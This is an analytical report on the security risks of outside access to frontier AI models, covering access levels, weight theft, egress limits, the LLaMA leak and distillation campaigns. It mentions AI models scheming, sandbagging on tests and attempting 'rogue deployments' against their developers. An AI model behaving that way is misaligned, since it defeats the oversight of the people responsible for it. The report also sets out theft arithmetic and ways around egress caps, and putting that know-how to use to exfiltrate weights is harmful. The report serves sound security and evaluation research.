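# Security risks of giving outside institutions access to frontier AI models

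## Why outsiders want access, and what could leak

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, called developers, train these models and control who may use them. Outside institutions, public or private, ask for access to test the models for dangers or research ways to make them safer. Developers grant some requests but narrow or refuse others, partly for security reasons. The access that lets an outsider examine a model can also help someone copy it, learn how the developer made it, or give more people a dangerous ability.

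An early proposal for international research on AI safety faced this problem. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) outlined four international bodies, including an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment. The Project would have large computing resources and its own engineers, and would get advanced models through agreements with the leading developers. It would recruit leading experts to work together on making AI systems reliable and hard to misuse. Ho and colleagues expected the UK and US governments, leading developers and civil society groups to start it, with broad membership later so that more of the world would recognise and use the results.

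The Project's researchers could do little without access to advanced models, but they could misuse that access. They might illegally copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. They might clone it by training another model to imitate its outputs. Or they might learn enough about its architecture or training process to build something similar. Developers' businesses depend on these assets, so Ho and colleagues thought it might be difficult to negotiate enough access for the Project to be useful. They added that access could spread dangerous technologies. Five of the eleven authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so this is partly the view of companies that would have to grant the access. Ho and colleagues also worried that the Project would draw safety researchers away from the companies that build the models. They suggested remedies such as restricting membership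 and siloing information, and said that some research doesn't need the newest models, but they left open whether the Project would be the best way to pursue safety research.

### Running a model and holding it

A product such as ChatGPT is built on a model, a neural network that uses a long chain of calculations to turn a piece of text into a prediction of what comes next. The architecture is the layout of those calculations. The weights are the numbers in them, many billions in a large model, and training adjusts these numbers until the predictions are good. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish the model from the *system* around it, which adds a user interface, data connections and safety filters. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google and after workshops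 with evaluators, developers and security specialists. The distinction between model and system matters for testing because a filter can hide what the model can do.

A trained model's weights are a set of files. Someone who has the files and enough suitable chips can run the model without anyone's permission. They can also alter it, for example by training it a little further so that it stops refusing harmful requests.

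Most people only run frontier models through an API, an interface that sends their requests to the developer's servers and returns the answers. The weights stay on those servers, and the developer can log each request, limit how many a user sends, block some of them and close the account. The developer loses this control once the weights are on somebody else's machine, and cannot get the files back. With an open-weight model, the developer gives up this control on purpose by letting anyone download the weights.

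### Three levels of access

Outside access to a model can range from sending it questions through an API to having a copy of its files. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to fill this gap. Each level sets how deeply testers can access the model, how much confidential information they receive, and how much time they have.

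Access Level 1 (AL1) is black-box access, in which the evaluator sends prompts and sees only what the model writes. It still gives evaluators more than customers get. They can question a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. If the model fails a question about a dangerous pathogen, that reasoning may show whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it.

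AL2 is grey-box access, meaning the evaluator can see or use some of the model's internals. The evaluator can fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) to see whether a hidden ability emerges. They can also read log-probabilities. Before a model picks its next token (a word or piece of a word), it gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only collect answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly.

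AL3 is white-box access, which lets the evaluator read the model's activations and gradients. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a prompt. Gradients show how a small change in an input or a weight would change the result. An evaluator can use activations to build a probe, a simple detector for internal signs of, for example, a model deliberately doing badly on a test.

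Deeper access comes with more information and more time. At AL1, the developer shares information such as the standing instructions it gives the model and the topics it left out of the training data. At AL3, it adds a detailed breakdown of the datasets and its full internal test reports. Charnock and colleagues call for at least 20 business days at AL1 and AL2, and more at AL3. Evaluators have often had much less time. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, had about a week.

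Charnock and colleagues accept that deeper access brings greater security risks, but they think existing technical and legal safeguards can probably contain them, and they say AL2 is clearly feasible for developers. They had less evidence for AL3, because although white-box methods had proved useful on open-weight models, no external evaluator had piloted them on a closed model as of January 2026. They therefore base their optimism about AL3 on how other industries handle confidential inspections.

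An evaluator with white-box access can read activations through an API while the weights remain on the developer's servers. Charnock and colleagues do not include a copy of the weights in what they allow at AL3. Hurel and colleagues adopted the same three labels but included reading the weights in AL3, so two people can agree on "AL3" and mean very different things. Somebody who can read every weight can in principle copy them all, so this difference probably matters more for the risk of theft than the whole step from AL1 to AL2.

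### Who the outsiders are

A loose group of nonprofits, companies and government institutes does the outside testing today, rather than a single body on the scale of CERN. These organizations, or their staff, are called external evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among the industry body's member developers, lists three uses for them: checking the developer's own tests, running different tests, and bringing expertise that the developer lacks.

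METR, a nonprofit, tests how well models carry out long tasks on their own and whether the systems for monitoring them work. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Irregular tests hacking ability, for instance with exercises like those OpenAI describes, in which a model must exploit weaknesses in a simulated environment to find hidden information. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, assessed 30 models for security-relevant abilities between 2023 and 2025, and it also attacks developers' safeguards to find their weak points. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. Since 2025 it has concentrated on national security, including possible hidden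 backdoors in AI systems from adversary countries.

A single release can involve several of these groups. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* reports that outside teams tested GPT-5 for long autonomous work, scheming, planning laboratory biology and offensive hacking. OpenAI gave them early checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved before it was finished.

Until recently, though, outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main objection to this, which is that some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the developer's own staff use the model internally, and depend as much on the company's monitoring and rules as on the model. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR examined Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and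 OpenAI and concluded that AI models at all four had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" in pursuit of their own goals. An evaluator with only public API access could hardly have found this out, because the finding concerns the companies' internal defences.

In September 2026 leaders of frontier developers promised to let evaluators work inside their companies. METR was the first to get what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like" access. Anthropic says it needs such evaluators because it cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that material would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are to see this material and report their conclusions to the public, but they might also leak it.

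OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November, with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gets six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and may read their raw chains of thought. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this is not comparable to employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive,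 Sam Altman, had promised.

Evaluators can be allowed to see more without being able to take more away, so having them work inside a company is not necessarily riskier. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by a team that includes Charnock, argues that evaluators on the premises can see more while the developer keeps stronger security controls than it could through an outside interface.

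### Three harms that can come apart

Ho and colleagues group three fears together: that someone copies a model, that the developer's business suffers, and that a dangerous technology spreads. The theft of a frontier model could cause all three, but a measure against one may do nothing about the others. For example, a confidentiality agreement can help a company recover damages, but it is no use against a stranger who has already downloaded the weights. Three of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues collected from across the AI industry show how each harm can occur without the other two.

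A model can leak without doing much other harm. In February 2023 Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues attribute the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. Meta had few sales to lose because it was giving LLaMA to researchers, not selling it. A leaked copy also gives no one a dangerous capability if the model cannot do anything very dangerous, and models from early 2023 were weak by present standards. Still, the leak followed directly from the kind of access that outside institutions ask for, and Meta could not undo it.

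A developer can also lose valuable secrets without anyone copying a model. In February 2025 the US Department of Justice charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and theft of trade secrets about the hardware and software platform of the data centres where Google trains its models. The harm that prosecutors alleged was to Google's business. Hurel and colleagues found too little detail to tell whether the theft had led to a full replica of a model. The accused was an insider, but an outsider with a detailed view of a developer's training systems could take the same sort of knowledge.

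WormGPT shows that a harmful capability can spread without theft. This chatbot for criminals appeared in 2023 as a tool for writing phishing messages and malicious software. It was a modified version of GPT-J, an open-weight model that its makers had already given away, so they lost no secrets or sales. Securing the weights of closed models would therefore not have stopped it. WormGPT's creator claimed to have fine-tuned it on data about malware, and it lacked the safeguards of mainstream models. How much it added to what criminals could already do is uncertain, since the account of its training comes from its seller. The worry about frontier models is a stronger version of this problem, called premature diffusion, in which a dangerous capability spreads before safeguards and defences against it are in place.

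## Theft of the model weights

A thief who obtains the weights of a frontier model gets a trained model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen copy costs far less, with the report citing an estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough chips to run the model.

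### Where the weights sit and who can read them

While a model is running, its weights are in the memory of the machines that run it. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but ordinary chips need them unencrypted to do calculations. Anyone with full control of such a machine can therefore, in principle, read the weights.

These machines often belong to several companies. According to Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026, the company's best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was available through Anthropic's own service and those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Claude Gov, a version for national security work, ran in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds.

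RAND distinguished five settings in which a developer has to protect a model: training, research, internal use, service through a public API, and "on-premises deployment", in which a separate organisation runs the model itself. On-premises deployment changes security the most, because the other organisation's administrators decide who can reach the files, and attackers can get in through its staff, suppliers and buildings.

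Most outside testing does not require giving the tester a copy of the weights. RAND pointed out that few uses of a model need free access to the full weights, so a developer can let people work through an interface that runs the model but makes copying hard. Around the time of RAND's interim report in 2023, OpenAI told VentureBeat that it gave third parties its most capable models through an API to keep control of the weights. Giving an evaluator this kind of access adds a user but does not create another place from which someone could steal the weights.

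Security specialists disagree about how many people should have access to the weights, even within the company that developed the model. Some of the 32 experts RAND interviewed thought a company could not secure its weights without cutting the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces would ease the disagreement by letting more people use the model without being able to copy it.

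A developer can lose the ability to monitor how its model is used when the model runs in somebody else's secure environment. Claude Gov is an example. Its users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks, so an outsider would probably find it harder to reach than a commercial service. But Anthropic stated in February 2026 that it did not monitor use of the model, so its staff would have had no usage records in which to spot misuse.

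### Why a developer cannot recall a stolen copy

Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the logging, usage limits and filters on the developer's servers, and can train away its refusals. If the developer later discovers a dangerous flaw, it can fix the flaw in its own service but not in the stolen copy.

A developer cannot undo the theft of model weights. The weights are ordinary data files, and every copy works as well as the original. A court can order a known person to delete the files, but this does not remove copies that the person has already passed on.

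Evaluators often want a "helpful-only" version of a model, and a thief who stole it would have no refusals to remove. For this reason, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on the security of AI companies, argues that developers should protect some internal models more strongly than the ones they sell. Its examples include helpful-only models and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave, both useful for safety research.

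### The LLaMA leak

Meta's experience with LLaMA shows how a developer can lose control of a model by sharing it for research. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (24 February 2023) announced four versions with 7 to 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Meta wanted outsiders to study problems such as bias, toxicity and false information, and argued that restricted access to large models had held this work back. Academics, industry laboratories, and people in government and civil society could apply for a copy, and Meta decided case by case. The licence allowed only noncommercial research.

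Within about a week, a member of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the files. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, this was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. 4chan users soon claimed to be running the model on their own machines. Vice did not establish how the poster had obtained the files.

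Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release as a balance between responsibility and openness. Meta also sent copyright complaints to websites that hosted the files. The code-sharing site GitHub took at least one collection offline, and the head of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, warned users against uploading the weights. These steps did not affect people who had already downloaded the weights. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices.

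In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They put "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread. They asked how many researchers had received the weights, how Meta had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering an API or a restricted environment on its own servers instead. They also noted that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, agreed to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money.

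Hurel and colleagues classed the leak as accidental exposure, a category for errors without an adversary, while Meta blamed people who evaded its rules. The senators blamed the decision to hand out the files at all. The senators' explanation seems the strongest, because once many outsiders had complete copies, one careless or dishonest recipient could make the model public. Vetting and a licence could make this less likely but could not stop a recipient from copying a file.

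The LLaMA leak is a close guide only to arrangements in which an outside institution receives a full copy of the weights, and it reveals much less about today's closed models. Nobody had to break into Meta's servers, so the leak is not evidence of how well a developer can guard weights that it keeps, or evidence against testing through an API. LLaMA was also small enough for hobbyists to use, whereas a frontier model with a trillion parameters needs a group of expensive server chips. Most 4chan users could not run a stolen frontier model, but a company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could rent or buy the hardware.

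### How long a theft takes

The size of a frontier model gives its owner one advantage over a thief, because large files take time to move:

time = size / bandwidth

The time needed to steal a model's weights over a network depends on their size and on the connection's bandwidth, the amount of data it carries per second. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 1 terabyte (8 trillion bits) of weights. Copying them out over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about 2.2 hours. If the network let out no more than 1 gigabyte a day, it would take 1,000 days. The largest version of LLaMA, about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, would take 17 minutes over the faster connection.

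Security staff call a cap of this kind an egress limit. It can help even if it doesn't make theft impossible, because part of a model is of little use and a thief who needs nearly three years to copy the whole model must stay hidden all that time. When Anthropic introduced such limits in May 2025, it explained that unusual traffic could reveal a theft in progress and let its systems block it. It expected the limits eventually to become low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise deeply compromised its systems, but they were not yet that low. Setting the limits had the side benefit of forcing Anthropic to work out which data normally left its systems and why.

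The formula also shows that a thief might get around a cap by storing each parameter in half a byte, which halves the transfer time but somewhat reduces the model's quality. Using several exits at once shortens the time further if each exit has its own allowance. A network cap also can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive, so RAND's strictest recommendations also cover physical access, with rules to stop even authorised staff from taking large amounts of data out of the room.

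RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought the limits were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. The answer probably depends on how much output the work requires. A gigabyte holds roughly 170 million English words, which is far more than a team of evaluators could read in a day but little for a service with millions of customers.

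White-box research is harder to fit under a cap. A hypothetical model with 100 layers and 10,000 two-byte activations per layer for each token would produce 2 megabytes of activations per token. A researcher who exported them all would use up the daily gigabyte on 500 tokens, about a page of text. An evaluator could instead analyse the activations where the model runs and export only the results, which is one reason for on-site work and secure enclaves. To send an institution its own copy of the model, the developer would have to lift the cap for that transfer, and the copy's security would then depend on the recipient's limits.

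Anthropic's use of egress limits is the most clearly documented among frontier developers. The company's February 2026 report describes network restrictions that make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect, but does not give the permitted transfer rate. *Closing the AI Security Gap* notes that Anthropic enforces these limits in the network, whereas RAND's requirements for resisting state hackers call for hardware enforcement, which an attacker who has taken over the software cannot simply switch off. The essay found some evidence that OpenAI may be taking similar steps, though less detail is public.

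### When several institutions hold a copy

Every additional copy gives a thief another place to try. If each of *n* holders has a probability *p* of losing the weights in a given year, and their losses are independent, the chance that all of them keep the weights safe is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Nobody has measured *p* for a frontier model. If it is 2% a year for each holder, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 4% with two holders and 11% with six. Over five years, the chance with six holders rises to about 45%. An international project that gave each of six member countries its own copy would take on this added risk, which it could avoid by letting them all use a single copy through an interface.

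The added risk also depends on how many copies already exist. If each holder has a 2% risk of theft, adding a second roughly doubles the total risk, but adding a sixth raises it only from 9.6% to 11.4%. A developer whose model already runs on several cloud services therefore has less reason to refuse an equally secure evaluator on these grounds than one that keeps every copy in-house. But equal security is a demanding condition, and a less secure holder can add much more risk. If five holders each have a 2% risk and the sixth has a 20% risk, the total is about 28%. Halving the risk at each of the first five would lower the total only to 24%, while cutting the sixth's risk to 2% would lower it to 11%.

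The least realistic assumption in the calculation is that thefts are independent. Holders may use the same software, cloud company or contractor, so that one flaw exposes them all. If *p* stays at 2%, shared weaknesses lower the combined risk, because several thefts tend to fall in the same year. In the extreme case, where either every holder loses the weights or none does, six holders have the same 2% risk as one.

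But *p* may not stay at 2%. New holders need connections to the developer and to each other, and an intruder who breaks into one may find passwords or technical details that help them break into another. A determined attacker will also look for the weakest holder instead of picking one at random. The 11% estimate could therefore be too high or too low. A developer would learn more from inspecting the weakest recipient than from refining the formula.

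### RAND's attack routes and security levels

RAND's 2024 report remains the main reference on how someone might steal weights and what it would take to stop them. It lists 38 routes in nine categories and reports that attackers had already used the vast majority of these routes against real targets. They include unpatched software, stolen passwords, corrupted suppliers, eavesdropping, bribery, planted job candidates and armed break-ins. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that could give an attacker full remote control of a device.

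Several of the routes to theft that RAND listed bear directly on outside access, including suppliers with access to information and "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data", which offer a way around an otherwise strong defence. Its experts broadly agreed that insiders were a significant threat, but were much less certain about what the best-equipped states could do. RAND suspected that its estimates were too low, because victims often take years to discover such attacks and governments rarely publicise them. It could identify only one or perhaps two leading models that had leaked irreversibly, LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral, but such a short list is weak evidence that thefts are rare.

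RAND derived five security levels (SLs) from these routes. Each level is intended to withstand a more capable attacker than the level below it and includes the measures of all lower levels.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Storage on servers only, tracking of copies |
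| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely separate network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND intended the levels as guidance for security teams, not as a certification standard. Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that it would probably require help from national security agencies. Commercial use makes SL5 harder to achieve because customers expect to reach a model over the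 internet at any time.

### Where developers stand in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of a developer's defences. In May 2025 it described ASL-3, a set of measures to guard weights against non-state attackers. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic says it plans for attacks by criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not by state programmes that specifically target the company or by about ten other groups with comparable resources.

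The same report lists ten controls. For example, a second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, and people with special privileges in the cloud systems must log in again every hour. The list still had ten controls in August, but a security blogger's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that Anthropic had blacked out caveats on six of them without revealing which six. An outsider therefore cannot tell how well any particular control works.

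Anthropic acknowledged in the August report that it could not reliably stop the most capable state attackers, and said that no other frontier developer could either. The 2026 essay on the security gap similarly placed frontier companies at roughly SL3. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), a companion study about protecting technical know-how, offers weaker support, stating that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels. None of these broad judgements amounts to an independent inspection of each company.

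Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent, for three reasons described in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a review by the blogger thezvi. Its models are spreading to new computing providers, some with less mature security. Better AI is helping attackers faster than defenders can adapt. And as developers make it harder to misuse or imitate a model through its normal service, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. Thezvi considered the present protections inadequate, especially for "Model 2", which Anthropic had disclosed in the August report.

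The institutions that might receive a copy of the weights have had less public scrutiny. Hurel and colleagues examined access by evaluation companies and independent researchers but excluded government regulators. A government institute might have guarded buildings, security-cleared staff and help from intelligence agencies, or it might be a small office with ordinary computers. A developer could not tell which from the institute's official status and would have to check before quantifying the risk.

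Having evaluators work inside the developer avoids creating a second copy of the weights, but Anthropic's protections have another gap here. ASL-3 does not cover "sophisticated insiders", whom Anthropic defines as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Embedded evaluators doing white-box work could fit this definition, depending on the systems they use, as many of the developer's own engineers already do.

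## Cloning a model from its outputs

Someone without access to a model's weights may still be able to reproduce much of what the model does by sending it prompts and training another model on the replies. This is called distillation, and the original model is called the teacher and the new one the student. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. A competitor can do the same with somebody else's model through any access that lets it send prompts and read the replies, even a customer account.

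### Collecting answers and training on them

The copier first chooses prompts that cover the skills they want, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. They send these to the teacher and store the answers. Then they take a student, usually a model that can already write fluently, and adjust its weights so that it gives the teacher's answers a higher probability.

Good prompts can be harder to get than answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing suitable prompts in bulk is expensive, while resending an old one costs only the price of a query. The paper therefore counts the distinct prompts a copier has separately from the queries the copier can afford.

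Alpaca was an early example. In March 2023, less than three weeks after Meta announced LLaMA, researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca by training the smallest version of LLaMA on 52,000 pairs of instructions and answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Alpaca followed instructions about as well as GPT-3.5. Most of Alpaca's knowledge probably came from the huge amount of text on which Meta had already trained LLaMA. The 52,000 answers mainly taught it to use that knowledge to follow instructions.

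### What one answer teaches

Suppose the teacher is completing the sentence "Take the tablets with". It gives "water" a probability of 60%, "food" 30% and "milk" 10%. The student currently gives them 80%, 15% and 5%.

A copier who receives only text sees one word, most often "water". Training works by reducing a number called the loss, and the usual loss for text is the cross-entropy on the teacher's tokens:

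loss = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *q*(*yₜ*)

*T* is the number of tokens in the teacher's answer, *yₜ* is the token at position *t*, and *q*(*yₜ*) is the probability the student gave that token given everything before it. For "water" the loss is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22. Training reduces the loss by raising the probability of "water", even though the student's probability for it is already too high. This error averages out only after the copier has collected many answers, 40% of which have "food" or "milk" instead.

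A copier who receives the teacher's probabilities can compare the two models' whole distributions at once, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ *p*(*v*) ln [*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*)]

The sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary, with *p* for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's. It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Here it is about 0.10, and reducing it immediately lowers the student's probability for "water" and raises its probabilities for the other two.

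The same copy minimizes both losses, because the average cross-entropy over everything the teacher might write equals the KL divergence plus a constant. The losses differ in how many queries the copier needs. Estimating the 10% for "milk" from text alone, with a standard error of one percentage point, takes about 900 samples at that point in the sentence. With log-probabilities, a single query gives that figure, as well as figures for other tokens and positions. Libon and colleagues note that many developers have restricted log-probabilities on their public APIs because of the risk of extraction, including recovery of part of a model's architecture.

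A student model also learns more from reasoning text than from a bare answer. An answer of "42" gives it only a number, while the working shows how to break the problem into steps. Jiang measured the difference with two open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, using 10,000 prompts. The student solved 67.8% of 500 competition mathematics problems when trained on full answers, but 31.4% when trained on answers without the working, which was worse than before any distillation. Training without the working did not reduce its programming ability, perhaps because a finished program already shows how to solve the problem.

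A copier may not need many such examples. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that solved 39.8% of the same 500 problems. After training on 1,000 examples from a teacher that gave no separate reasoning, it solved about 43%. When they instead used 1,000 examples with reasoning from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, it solved up to 53.4%. The teachers differed in other ways too, so reasoning text may not explain the whole gap. Distillation is also not certain to work, as only 19 of their 24 student models improved on the models they started from.

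Charnock and colleagues want outside evaluators to read a model's chain of thought even at the lowest of their three access levels, and to see its log-probabilities at the next. The large closed developers usually show customers only a summary of the reasoning. Given the results above, a query from an evaluator's account could be considerably more useful to someone copying the model than the same query from a customer's account.

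### The accusations of 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying from its Claude models. It reported over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically sensitive questions |
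| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total and DeepSeek for less than 1%. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the companies bought access from resellers who spread requests over many accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers.

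Other developers made similar complaints that month. Google described an attack on its Gemini model that used 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had written code to access American models, Just Security reported.

The list of accused companies grew over the summer. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. ThePrint reported that it names seven China-based labs in this period and that Anthropic linked the largest campaign to Alibaba. Only one of the misuse cases, a distillation case, involved Anthropic's most capable models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class.

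On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the same accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They described distillation as the core of these companies' development, and said Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

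OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that users had induced OpenAI's models to reproduce protected reasoning in readable form, without breaking the encryption or getting into stored conversations. OpenAI first noticed the activity on 1 July. It saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when it stopped the operation. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but was unsure whether the rest was related.

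China's Ministry of Commerce had already answered the agencies on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes a spokesperson who called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies use too. The spokesperson said the allegations were groundless and promised countermeasures if the US acted on them. In July the ministry had claimed that many US companies had distilled Chinese models.

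The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The US agencies and Anthropic accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to false accounts, evasion of regional limits and breaches of the terms of use, and saying that everybody distils doesn't answer those objections. But the ministry's case is stronger when American officials treat a Chinese model's quality as a sign of theft.

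### From suspicious traffic to a better rival

A developer can observe the traffic on its own servers, including the prompts, accounts, payments and timing, but it has to infer who is responsible. Anthropic says it linked each campaign to a company with high confidence, using network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. Johnson found no technical evidence for the attribution in OpenAI's post, and OpenAI declined to add any "for security reasons". Outsiders can't check the underlying records in either case.

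How a rival uses the answers is even harder to observe, because the training happens on the rival's own computers. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' work. But the scale of a campaign reflects how hard a company tried, and is little evidence of how much its model improved.

The advisory also has a problem with dates. NSA, CISA and FBI list the models they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic did not release until September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. The entry may be a drafting error or refer to later versions of V3, but it makes the advisory poor evidence about how DeepSeek built R1.

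The case against MiniMax is the most detailed. Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and matched the timing to MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours. If the attribution is right, MiniMax was very probably collecting training data. How much its model improved as a result is unknown, because nobody outside the company can compare it with a version trained without Claude's answers.

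Anthropic goes further and says that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. This claim deserves some caution because Anthropic uses it to defend US export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. In July, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that independent researchers were sceptical of a similar claim about Kimi K3. They saw no good evidence of distillation, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations, although a company can innovate and copy at the same time.

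Claude's answers could not have provided most of a rival's general knowledge. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens of output, the total would be about 16 billion tokens. A developer might use 15 trillion tokens for a large model's initial training, about a thousand times as many. The answers could still have mattered a great deal late in training, when developers teach a model to reason and use tools. The small experiments show that a thousand good examples can make a visible difference at that stage.

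### What distillation fails to copy

The student learns to behave like the teacher on the kinds of prompts the copier sent, without receiving the teacher's weights. It may not pick up an ability that none of those prompts required, and it may also lack the teacher's safeguards.

Students often remain weaker than their teachers even on the skills they were trained for. Jiang's student solved 67.8% of the mathematics problems against its teacher's 78.4%, and 91.5% of a set of programming problems against 98.8%. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in an April memo that the Chinese copies lack the full capabilities of the originals but sell for less.

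Anyone copying a model also needs to be able to train models well. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes its successful approaches more likely. Reinforcement learning alone gave higher accuracy than distillation alone in all but one comparison. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best.

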